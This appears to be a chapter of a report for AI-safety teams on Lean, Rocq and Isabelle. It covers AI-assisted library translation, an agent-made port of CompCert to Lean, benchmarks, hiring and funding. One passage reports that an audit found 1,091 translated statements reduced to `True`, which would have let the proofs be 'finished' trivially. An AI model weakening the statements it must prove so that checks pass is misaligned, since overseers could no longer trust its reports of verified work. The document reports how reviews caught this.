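Blanqui and Gontard (2026), in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, used this route to bring HOL Light's analysis library, with more than 20,000 theorems, into Rocq. A plain translation would have given Rocq users a second set of natural numbers, unrelated to their own. So for each HOL Light type or function, Blanqui and Gontard chose a Rocq replacement and proved that it has the original's defining properties. For example, HOL Light defines addition as a function for which 0 + n = n and (m + 1) + n = (m + n) + 1. Rocq's addition satisfies both equations, so anything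 proved from them in HOL Light also holds for Rocq's addition. This matching is called alignment, and they wrote Rocq tactics that automate much of it.

Users get theorems about Rocq's own numbers, checked by Rocq's kernel, but the translated proofs are not readable or editable. They fill 91 GB, and Rocq needs 21 hours to check them on a machine where HOL Light checks and records the originals in two and a half hours. The translation also adds three axioms that make Rocq's logic classical. Older versions of Rocq were inconsistent with these axioms, and allowing them was one of the main reasons for changing the logic in version 8.0. Before adding axioms for a translation, it is worth checking that they are safe in the target system.

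Blanqui and Gontard expect that others could adapt the method to Isabelle as a source and Lean as a target. That would help the team in the example, but so far it is only a suggestion.

A third tool, rocq-lean-import, loads files exported from Lean into Rocq. It preserves Lean's definitions but doesn't align them with Rocq's, so users end up with a second set of natural numbers. The tool is therefore inconvenient for reusing Lean theorems, but very useful for checking a translation.

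### Proving that a translation is faithful

The company Theorem used rocq-lean-import to check an AI translation of *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook on functional programming and program proofs. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how an AI agent first translates a Rocq definition or statement into Lean. Then rocq-lean-import loads the Lean version into Rocq, where the agent must prove that it is equivalent to the original.

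Two types are equivalent if there are functions in both directions that undo each other. This test doesn't work for theorems, because any two true statements imply each other, so `True` would count as a translation of "this compiler is correct". Theorem therefore requires each type and function in one statement to correspond to a type or function in the other.

Agents translated and verified 1,237 of the 1,276 statements without help. The other 39 depended on six very hard statements. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. About 6,000 lines of Rocq became 25,000 lines of Lean, and proving that the two match took about 215,000 lines. For an earlier version, *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) gives 60,000 lines of Lean and 720,000 lines of proof.

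The translation covers the textbook's statements, not its proofs, so Lean users have to prove the theorems again. The equivalence proofs also assume that two of Rocq's kinds of proposition are the same, because Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal and Rocq by default doesn't. Gross points out that the strict test encourages the model to copy the structure of the Rocq code, even where a Lean user would write something more natural.

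### How the agents ported CompCert

Wang and colleagues ported the verified part of CompCert 3.17 from Rocq to Lean, proofs as well as statements, for x86-64 processors only. They used GPT-5.6 Sol until mid-September 2026 and GPT-6 Astra after that. About 149,000 lines of Rocq became about 392,000 lines of Lean. Lean has checked all 4,908 proof obligations, which are theorems and similar claims that the team had listed in advance, and the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms.

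Before the main translation, agents looked for design problems that could spoil later work. They found 30 and tested solutions to the most important ones.

One problem was how to describe programs that run forever. For a server that keeps sending the message "ready", CompCert needs an infinite sequence of events, called a trace. Rocq has coinductive types for this purpose, so a user can define a trace as an event followed by another trace, with no end. Lean 4.33 allows coinductive definitions of propositions but not of data. The agents instead represented a trace as a function that gives the event at each position:

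```lean
-- simplified sketch
abbrev Trace (Event : Type) := Nat → Event

def tail {Event : Type} (t : Trace Event) : Trace Event :=
  fun n => t (n + 1)
```

For the server, the function returns "ready" at every position. Removing the first event just shifts the positions by one.

CompCert also builds traces by joining finite chunks of events. If the first chunks have lengths 2, 3 and 4, the event at position 5, counting from 0, is the first one in the third chunk. To find it, the Lean function skips two events and then three more. The search always ends because every chunk contains at least one event. If chunks could be empty, it might run forever, and Lean would not accept the definition.

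The new representation also changed what "equal" means. In Lean, two functions that agree at every position are equal, whereas in Rocq two coinductive traces can contain the same events without being provably equal. A statement that used ordinary equality might therefore have changed meaning slightly in translation. The agents kept CompCert's separate relation for "has the same events", proved that it corresponds to agreement at every position, and checked the places where CompCert uses ordinary equality.

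The port also had to keep CompCert's rule against overlaps, which stops two cells in a program's memory before a compiler pass from matching the same cell afterwards. If an agent had simplified CompCert's memory relation to "matching cells hold the same value", two cells in the original program could both have matched one cell in the compiled program, with 0 in all three. When the original program then wrote 1 to the first cell, the compiled program would write 1 to the shared cell, but the second cell would still hold 0. The agents proved this counterexample in Lean.

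The team divided the development into 166 units. Agents translated the definitions and exact statements in parallel and postponed most of the proofs. Other agents then compared the results with the Rocq source.

In the first audit, they found that 1,091 statements had become `True`. In effect, the Lean files contained theorems like this one:

```lean
-- simplified sketch
theorem pass_is_correct : True := trivial
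```

Lean accepts this, and it contains no `sorry` and needs no axioms. An agent could have "finished" all 1,091 proofs this way in seconds. The project's builds hadn't caught anything either, because the file meant to build the whole project imported none of the translated modules, so Lean had compiled only that file.

The expert tentatively suggested replacing each `True` with `sorry`. An agent pointed out that the statements would still be missing and had to be reconstructed from the Rocq source, with only the proofs left out.

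The agents completed eleven broad rounds of review and repair. The number of units with a critical finding peaked at 104 and fell to one in the last round. Some later findings were subtle. In one case, the agents had replaced an inductive definition of list membership with a logically equivalent formula. Later proofs relied on the induction principle that came with the original definition, so the agents had to restore it.

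Review and repair used about 59% of the recorded tokens. Wang and colleagues think they could have stopped sooner, because the last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third round. A team doing its own port won't know when it has found the last such problem, so I would still budget at least as much for review as for proofs.

In the proof stage, agents had to prove the statements the team had accepted, without changing them. An automated process added 4,267 proofs to the 170 already finished. The expert then stopped it and started guided sessions for the remaining 471, deciding which files to work on and when to start afresh while the agents still found the proofs.

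The agents could change a statement only after showing that it was false, not just because its proof had stalled. They did so in two cases near the end. In one case, a faulty conversion between number formats turned 1.0 into a value that became 0 when converted to an integer.

Wang and colleagues count only three of the expert's 1,071 substantive messages as technical direction. Nearly all the others were about coordination, such as assigning files or scheduling reviews. But the number of messages is a poor measure of how much expertise that coordination took, so the port doesn't show that a beginner could have run it.

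The recorded sessions used 83.5 billion tokens. About 3,000 sessions have no usage figures, so the real total is higher. At the average price per token of the Rocq agent's run on the 2025 Putnam problems, the recorded tokens would cost about $77,000. This estimate is rough because the models and their prices differ.

### What nobody has proved about the port

Lean has checked that the ported compiler is correct according to the Lean definitions of C and x86-64 assembly. No theorem establishes that these definitions match the ones in Rocq. The evidence that they match comes from the audits and tests.

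The tests of the compiler itself are strong. With optimisation switched on, both versions compiled 18,807 programs and produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. The team also deliberately introduced faults into several of the Lean version's passes, and the comparison detected every one. In a separate test, 202 functions gave identical results on 37.4 million inputs.

However, these tests can't detect some errors in the definition of C that the theorem uses. Suppose the Lean version mistakenly counted every addition as undefined behaviour. CompCert's theorem doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour, so it would still be provable, but it would no longer apply to any program that adds two numbers. The compiler's behaviour wouldn't change, so every test would still pass. The mistake could only be found by comparing the Lean definition of C with the original Rocq one.

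That comparison wasn't quite complete, since 25 of the 166 units had no accepted result in the last review of the list of obligations, and the expert waived the remaining planned checks. For basic floating-point arithmetic, the port relies on Lean's own model, and the tests are the only evidence that that model agrees with CompCert's.

A team that needs more certainty could prove that the two compilers' definitions of C and assembly match, including the definitions they depend on. It wouldn't have to prove that the compilers match at every stage, because the final theorem mentions only C and assembly. Theorem's method of loading Lean definitions back into Rocq might work here, though the new representation of traces would probably fail a strict part-by-part comparison.

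### Was the compiler easier to improve in Lean?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents could improve the compiler more in Lean than in Rocq. They gave each of three models 24 active hours in each system to make compiled programs run faster without breaking the correctness proof. The table gives the reduction in running time compared with the original CompCert, for 29 small programs and for ten inputs from SPEC, a standard set of larger programs.

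| Model | Small programs: Rocq | Small programs: Lean | SPEC: Rocq | SPEC: Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Most strikingly, Astra added three new optimisations, with proofs, in Lean and none in Rocq. It also completed 106 full builds of different versions in Lean and 40 in Rocq.

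Some of the difference comes from the starting point and from variation in the measurements. All three Lean trials began with the same compiler, which had already changed since the port's first release. Over the 39 test cases, the programs it compiled took 1.8% less time than the original compiler's in Astra's trial, 3.2% less in DeepSeek's and 0.4% more in Kimi's, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little. Measured from its own starting point, Astra's gain in Lean was about 9%, still far more than its gain in Rocq.

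We don't know the reason for this gap, because each model had only one run in each system. Astra may know Lean better, or Lean's automation may have helped. The port's files may be easier for an agent to work with, since agents had just written them. Astra may also have had a good idea in only one run. Several runs from each starting point would help to rule out luck, but separating the other causes would also require changing the code's layout and the tools. However, the final Lean compiler took about twice as long as the original CompCert to compile a program, while the improved Rocq version took only 5% longer.

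### Why single attempts mostly fail

*ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) reported much worse results. It tested five models on translating files between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, in all twelve directions. GPT-5.5 did best, successfully translating 29.1% of the files that contained only statements and 10.5% of those with proofs. Most of its successes with statements were translations into HOL Light, and its success rate for translating statements into Lean, Rocq or Isabelle was about 12%.

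Libraries were the main obstacle. GPT-5.5 translated 29.7% of the proofs in small files that used their own definitions instead of a library, but only 5.2% of those in files from real libraries. Whether two systems had similar logics made little difference.

The CompCert port succeeded despite these obstacles because the agents worked in a very different way:

- In ITPEval, a model had one attempt, with no tools and no error messages. The CompCert agents could compile their work, read the errors and try again, over more than 12,000 recorded sessions.
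- ITPEval counted a file as a failure if anything in it was wrong. The library files had 21 lemmas on average. A model that had a 95% chance of translating each lemma correctly would finish only about a third of such files. The CompCert team kept every finished proof and assigned only the others again.
- The CompCert agents ported the supporting libraries as well, which make up almost 30% of the Lean code. They therefore rarely had to find a Mathlib counterpart for something in Rocq.

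The models were also newer, but feedback alone can make a large difference. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues translated 478 of 488 competition problem statements into Rocq using older models that received their errors as feedback over several rounds. In ITPEval, GPT-5.5 translated only 30.7% of the statements from the same collection, though that figure covers all twelve translation directions, and the model did not have the English descriptions that the Rocq project also used.

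Both ITPEval and the CompCert port show that a translated file can compile without preserving the original's meaning. Wu and colleagues took 322 translated statements that Lean had accepted and tried to prove each one equivalent to a trusted version, succeeding with 54%. Some of the rest are correct, because the automatic search sometimes misses a proof, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on compilation alone. Experts who checked 150 of the Rocq competition problems found three errors. At that rate, a development with as many statements as CompCert would have about a hundred wrong ones.

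Proof terms can give a model more information because they contain every logical step. In *Babel-formal*, Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau trained models to turn a proof term into an ordinary tactic script in Lean or Rocq. They tested this on 117 lemmas and got the best results by combining it with direct translation by GPT-5. The method suits Lean and Rocq because both produce proof terms anyway, whereas an Isabelle team would first have to record them.

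### Ports to and from Isabelle

No AI-made port to or from Isabelle on the scale of CompCert seems to have been published, but people have moved a lot of mathematics into Isabelle by hand. Paulson jokes that if Isabelle has sometimes surpassed HOL Light on the list of 100 theorems, it is because he "stole so many of their formalisations".

Wu and colleagues found that models were fairly good at writing Isabelle statements but poor at writing Isabelle proofs. Across all five models, they successfully translated 17.6% of statement files from Lean to Isabelle and 4.3% from Isabelle to Lean. For proofs, the rates were 1.9% and 3.2% respectively. Wu and colleagues suggest that Isabelle's structured style may help a model write a well-formed statement, but a complete proof also needs the right intermediate facts and good control of the automation.

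*Lean2Isabelle* describes a system in which a model first writes the Isabelle statement and then, in a separate step, writes a theory that proves it. This is a sensible design for a safety project because a person can review the statement before the model attempts the proof.

### Does the choice of system still matter?

The CompCert port supports part of Paulson's argument that the choice of system will stop mattering because AI can easily translate legible proofs. A team that chooses Rocq today and needs Lean in two years probably won't lose its work. Legibility may matter less than he thinks, because the agents ported CompCert even though its proofs are mostly tactic scripts. In ITPEval, HOL Light's terse proofs were successfully translated into Lean slightly more often than Isabelle's readable ones (17 out of 370, compared with 12), but these numbers are too small to show much.

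Large developments are not easy to move. Moving CompCert took six weeks and tens of billions of tokens, and there is still no proof that the result matches the original. Even Paulson still thinks the choice of system matters, since he says people should use Lean if their colleagues use it or if its libraries contain the results they need.

A port also leaves two copies to maintain. If someone finds an error in CompCert's description of an instruction, as has happened before, the Rocq developers fix the definition and repair their proofs. Someone must then make the same change in Lean, repair a different set of proofs, and check that the two definitions still agree. Changes made first in Lean cause the same problem. Astra's new optimisations exist only in Lean, so the two compilers have already begun to diverge.

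AI can do some of this work. *Port Libraries Between Coq and Lean* describes a January 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT-4 translated about 400 lines of definitions for a toy processor from Rocq to Lean. After a bug was fixed in the Rocq version, the model correctly identified the differences between the two copies and updated the Lean one, with only a couple of simple syntax errors. But the project had no proofs to repair, and a person could read all the definitions in one sitting.

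How much work it takes to maintain a port depends on how the team made it. After a symbolic translation, a program can translate the new version again, and people only have to repair the alignments that have changed. With Theorem's method, a mismatch between the two copies makes an equivalence proof fail, so the team finds out the next time it rebuilds. A port like CompCert's has no such check, so the team would have to repeat the tests and the audit of the affected parts for each new version.

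A safety team can avoid most of this by maintaining only one copy. If it moves its own theorem about oversight from Isabelle to Lean, it can keep the old files as a record and make all further changes in Lean. If it borrows a result from another team's development, it can port only the definitions and lemmas the result needs. It should note the exact version it copied, so later readers can check whether the original has changed.

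## Whom can a safety project hire, and who pays for the tools?

Lean attracts mathematicians, students and AI companies. Rocq is strongest among programming-language researchers and engineers who verify software, and Isabelle among logicians and groups that verify operating systems. A safety project can recruit from any of these communities, but it will probably have to teach new staff either the proof assistant or the safety research. It will also depend on the proof assistant's maintainers and their funders.

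### Who uses each system?

The best data are about Rocq. *Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users* (de Almeida Borges, Casanueva Artís and colleagues, 2023) analyses a survey that 466 people answered in February 2022, when Rocq was still called Coq. About 54% worked in academia, 32% were students and 46% had a doctorate. Of the 372 recent users in the main analysis, about two thirds used Coq to verify software. The organisers' forum post, *Coq Community Survey 2022 Results*, adds that most of the researchers were computer scientists and that more respondents than expected worked in the private sector. Half the respondents lived in France or the United States, according to *Summary of results from the Coq Community Survey 2022*. The organisers advertised mainly on Coq's own forums, so they probably reached committed users more often than casual ones.

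In 2023 de Almeida Borges and colleagues knew of no public summary of a similar survey for Lean or Isabelle. De Moura (2026) reports in *The State of Lean* that more than 90,000 different users installed Lean's VS Code extension between the start of 2024 and January 2026, 17,000 of them in the last quarter of 2025. Lean FRO reports that the community's chat had over 10,000 members by September 2024, and that universities had taught more than 50 courses with Lean by May 2025.

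These numbers don't measure how many people could take a job. Stanford AI for Lean, a student group, had about 90 members on its chat server in spring 2026, but only 12 to 15 came to its weekly meetings. *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025) reports that students who stopped attending said they had no time to learn Lean because it seemed to matter little for their studies.

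Volunteers also have limited time. A group of software engineers spent occasional weekends on a Lean proof of the prime number theorem and made slow progress. In June 2025, 57 early-career researchers came to a two-week workshop in New York, where participants finished the remaining steps in five eight-hour days (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*). A safety project with a deadline should therefore budget for full, paid days of work, even if the community is large.

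Kevin Buzzard thinks Lean appealed to mathematicians partly because it had "no history", whereas the older systems already had followings among constructivists and computer scientists. CSLib is a newer effort to attract computer scientists to Lean too.

The Archive of Formal Proofs has 566 authors, which is the closest thing to a count of Isabelle users, though many will have moved on to other work. A project that needs an Isabelle expert would probably do better to write to a few groups than to advertise widely. The TUM group in Munich, which develops Isabelle with Wenzel and Paulson, describes its research as proving properties of programs and building tools for that purpose. The seL4 developers and Amazon's hypervisor team also have people with long experience of large Isabelle proofs.

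### What employers ask for and pay

A safety project can hire a Lean expert by the day. *Mathlib Initiative* (Commelin, August 2025) advertised part-time research posts suited to current Mathlib contributors and a full-time post for an infrastructure engineer. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mathematical Research Engineer, Mathlib Initiative* lists the part-time terms as at least one full day a week, fully remote, for $320 to $640 a day. At those rates, ten days of reviewing a project's central definitions would cost $3,200 to $6,400. Contractors can fit this work around research and teaching, so the project could hire people who would not leave a university for it.

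These rates come from a charity, and companies may have to pay more. De Moura's list of Lean users includes Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom. Another start-up, Pramaana Labs, launched publicly in June 2026 with $27 million for verification in Lean. A safety project hiring from Lean's large community therefore competes with well-funded firms.

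Posts on Rocq's forum in May 2026 included advertisements for a permanent research position at Mines Paris and a job at the AI for Math Fund, which pays for work on AI and formal mathematics. In *Technical Associate position at the AI for Math Fund*, Renaissance Philanthropy asks for a strong mathematical and technical background, and especially for recent doctorates in mathematics or computer science. It also posted the job elsewhere, so it seems to care more about general ability than about a particular proof assistant.

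Students are cheaper to hire for small tasks. Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Summer Fellowship planned to place seven students with research teams for ten weeks in 2026. A safety project could copy this format, although ten weeks leaves a student little time to work after learning the proof assistant.

### Which skills carry over?

In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), an engineer at the verification company Galois divides his work in Lean into five tasks: deciding which concepts and theorems a theory needs, expressing them in Lean, splitting large theorems into lemmas, proving the lemmas, and finding out why Lean rejected something. Deciding what a theory needs and splitting theorems are much the same in Rocq and Isabelle. The other three tasks depend more on the system's types, library and error messages.

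Suppose a team stores an agent's permissions as a list and wants to prove that merging two lists gives the same result in either order. Merging `[read]` with `[send]` gives `[read, send]` in one order and `[send, read]` in the other, which are different lists. An experienced user of any proof assistant would see that the theorem is false because lists are ordered, and that the team should use finite sets instead. If the project used a proof assistant that was new to this person, they would still have to learn what it calls finite sets and which lemmas its library has about them.

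| | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of finite sets | `Finset` in Mathlib | `gset` in the std++ library | `fset` in the distribution |
| Building a project | Lake | Often Dune, with opam for packages | `isabelle build` |
| Common editors | VS Code | Emacs, RocqIDE, VS Code | Isabelle/jEdit |

Experienced people can also make mistakes with build tools. Wenzel (2026) explains in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* that he had to replace a release straight away because of confusion over the options for `isabelle build`.

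Moving between Rocq and Lean is probably easier than moving from either to Isabelle, because Rocq and Lean have logics from the same family and both use proof terms. The 2022 survey weakly supports this. The other proof assistant that most Coq users had tried was Agda, which also has dependent types, though the organisers had advertised the survey on Agda's chat.

Few people report how long it takes to learn a proof assistant. Zhang finished his first Lean project in three months of part-time work, but he already knew the mathematics well and had help from language models. The Galois engineer, who had worked in automated reasoning for years, taught himself Lean in 2025 and felt "stupid and frustrated", more than with any other kind of tool. He doesn't say how many hours he spent. He quotes Nick Benton, who in 2006 described his first few weeks with Coq (now Rocq) in almost the same words.

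Becoming an expert also takes much more than getting started. In the 2022 survey, people with more than five years of Coq experience were 32 percentage points more likely than those with two to five years to check their proofs automatically after every change, and 19 points more likely to use Coq's automation. De Almeida Borges and colleagues warn that such differences don't establish a cause. Still, a candidate who has finished a course may not know the habits that keep a large development working. *QED in Context*, which observed 30 people doing their everyday work in Coq and Lean, notes that even experts find these tools hard to use well.

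### Who pays for Lean?

For several years after 2015, only de Moura and one graduate student, Sebastian Ullrich, added code to Lean. The Lean FRO hired eleven people in its first year. Its parent organisation, Convergent Research, gave it a five-year mission ending in mid-2028. The Lean FRO will then disband and become a foundation like those behind Rust and Linux, according to the Simons Foundation.

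A few large donors provide much of Lean's funding. Simons Foundation International gave $5 million. Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million in July 2025 (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). Half went to the Lean FRO for a three-year project on editors and documents, and half went to the Mathlib Initiative. Harmonic made its first donation in February 2026. In July 2026 Amazon made the largest single donation in the Lean FRO's history, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. The article gives no amount, but it was presumably more than $5 million, given the earlier gifts. Lean lists further support from XTX Markets in September.

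The Mathlib Initiative is legally a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy. Oliver Nash, who works on it, said it could stay part of Renaissance Philanthropy indefinitely or become an independent non-profit. It hires professional reviewers because volunteers can't keep up with Mathlib's growth. XTX Markets also backs Renaissance Philanthropy's wider work on AI for mathematics. So one firm and its founder help pay for Lean's core, its library and some of the research that uses them, and all three could lose funding if the two backers lost interest.

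Amazon has a different kind of influence, since it employs de Moura and is now a major donor. Byron Cook, who leads its automated reasoning group, says Amazon wants Lean developed outside the company because customers and auditors trust a proof more when they can inspect the tools behind it. That gives Amazon a good reason to leave the Lean FRO independent, but their interests could still diverge.

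The Lean FRO's plans already reflect the demand from AI companies. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, it promises better tools for AI agents, partly because customers asked for them, and declines to build a debugger because agents are already good at isolating bugs. These priorities will suit a safety team that works mainly through agents, but may not suit engineers who debug by hand.

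De Moura has also promised that 2026 will be the last year with major changes to the language and standard library. If he keeps that promise, new staff will have less to relearn and old proofs will need fewer repairs.

### Who pays for Rocq and Isabelle?

French academic institutions, most notably Inria, funded Rocq almost alone for many years, according to the Rocq Consortium's *Sustaining the evolution of Coq while giving a voice to stakeholders*. The consortium, which Inria hosts, is trying to raise money from other sources. Organisations can donate, become members or buy a support subscription. Members and subscribers help decide how some of the engineering time is spent, so a safety organisation that depended on Rocq could pay for work it needed.

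Many people share the maintenance. Rocq's *Extensions*, for example, lists six maintainers for the standard library and further teams for parts such as program extraction. But some useful tools depend on one person. According to Rocq's notes for version 9.0, Jason Gross maintained the program that reduces a failing Rocq file to a small example.

Isabelle has less formal organisation than Lean or Rocq. When Zhang, a contractor at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, wrote about an American spending law, Isabelle's release manager, Makarius Wenzel, called it an "organisation sui generis". A publicly funded safety team might face similar questions from its purchasing department, and should find out early whether it must name a legal entity as the supplier.

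In January 2025, *An Isabelle Foundation?* proposed an organisation that would attract money from industry, hire people and perhaps obtain computing resources. June Andronick had recommended the Linux Foundation, which already manages the seL4 Foundation and separates funders from developers. Wenzel and Fabian Huch preferred an independent body because they worried the Linux Foundation would dictate policies. The Archive of Formal Proofs could use the computing resources once the Munich group that hosts its servers closes.

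A company can also pay for Isabelle work directly. In 2015, Sketis' *General notes on proposals*, on Wenzel's website, suggested that people donate towards a particular improvement, hire Wenzel as a contractor or invite him to their research group. This could get a specific feature built quickly, but it would make the project depend even more on one person.

### What happens if the money stops?

All three systems are open source, so a finished proof will still run in the version it was written for. The greater danger is that nobody will fix new bugs. Lean's developers proposed a fix for the Collatz bug in an hour, and a paid team makes such a fast response much easier. If the Lean FRO's successor had a quarter of the staff, users might wait longer for fixes or have to rely on the independent checkers.

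The money behind Lean could shrink if AI companies and a few donors changed their priorities, and the move to a foundation in 2028 will be the first test of that funding. Rocq depends heavily on French public research, which has supported it for more than three decades but offers less money for sudden needs. Isabelle has survived for forty years on university posts and small contracts, so it probably needs less money than Lean to keep going. Its weakness is that few people know its core well.

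None of this matters much for a project that ends in a year. A team that plans to rely on a verified gatekeeper for ten years should train at least one member to build the proof assistant from source, run its tests and apply a fix. It should also keep its own copies of every library it uses.

### Which systems do safety-minded employers use?

Most safety-minded employers whose tools are known use more than one system. Atlas Computing built the toy processor model from *Port Libraries Between Coq and Lean* in both Rocq and Lean because it worried that researchers would waste effort on duplicate libraries or be unable to use the system they needed. Theorem needed both systems to check its translation of a Rocq textbook. Someone who reads both languages would be more useful to either employer than a specialist in one.

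Amazon uses Isabelle for its hypervisor and Lean for access policies. Lean-based proofs also cover the policy language in Bedrock AgentCore, which customers use to keep AI agents within set limits. Cook says the scariest failures are policies with a subtle gap that lets an agent do something its designers never intended, and that formal verification eliminates this risk. A proof about the policy language can't eliminate it alone, because somebody also has to state what the designers of each policy intended and prove that the policy allows nothing else. A safety project most needs people who can do this for AI agents, whether they learned in Lean or elsewhere.

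Other possible funders or partners are the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit that promotes provably safe AI. The guaranteed safe AI approach doesn't require any particular proof assistant. Before choosing one, an applicant should ask which systems the funder's reviewers can read and which existing code the new work must connect to.

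Funders may not accept that formalizing more mathematics in itself contributes to safety. Rajarshi, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, argued on a forum for effective altruists that there is no systematic way to train people to formalize graduate-level mathematics. He was raising money to produce human-written proofs as training data for AI. A commenter replied that he hadn't explained why more contributors to Mathlib would make AI safer, and that the plan seemed to address AI that makes mistakes rather than AI that is too capable. I think the objection is right, though limited. Training in Lean helps a safety project only if the trainee later works on the project's statements, and most new Lean users have no reason to do so.

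### Do AI provers reduce the need for specialists?

AI agents reduce the number of people who write proofs, but so far they have not removed the need for someone who understands the formalization. An engineer at Galois had Claude Code formalize a paper he and his colleagues wrote in 2009 about concurrent programs. He told the agent what to do next, had it write each statement before its proof, and wrote almost no Lean himself. When he described the work, he was about halfway through the plan and had 2,535 lines of Lean, about half of them proofs.

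He estimated that the agent made the work slower than doing it by hand. Ordinary errors took little time to fix because Lean reported them, but the rare conceptual mistakes that Lean accepted took much longer. The agent would write a mistake into a comment, then later read the comment and treat it as true, which spread the mistake to other definitions. He needed his own experience with proof assistants to find and correct these mistakes.

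Newer models have changed the balance, as the compiler proof in Rocq and the port of CompCert to Lean show. But the people who led both projects knew the subject well, and nobody has shown a beginner getting the same results. Amazon says one of its scientists used a language model with Lean to verify a storage protocol for the Aurora database in "a fraction of the time" that manual work would have taken. That claim is harder to assess, because when Computer Weekly asked for figures, de Moura compared the proof with exhaustive testing and did not say how long the work took.

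According to de Moura, the engineer now specifies what must hold, the AI system finds the proof, and Lean checks it. The Lean FRO works this way on Hex, its collection of verified algebra libraries, where staff write the specifications and agents write the programs and proofs. Specifications are harder to write for a concept like "overseer" than for algebra.

Many safety projects could therefore manage with one full-time researcher who knows the safety question, plus a proof-assistant expert for a few days a month. The researcher can learn to read the chosen system's language and direct the agents. The expert sets up the first definitions, looks for hypotheses that nothing satisfies, and reviews every later change to a definition. If the project verifies an operating system or a compiler, the expert's job is full-time, because the definitions of the language and the machine are much larger.

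A project can test either person with the same exercise. It gives the candidate three short, flawed statements, each written in plain English and in the system they know best, and asks what each one guarantees and how they would repair it. The statements could be the quantilizer bound with `g a * q` in place of `g a / q`, the policy evaluator that never grants access, and the stop-button theorem that lets the agent wait a million steps. A candidate who finds the faults in Isabelle can learn Lean's `Finset` later, but one who proves all three without noticing anything wrong would be a poor choice, however fluent they are in Lean.
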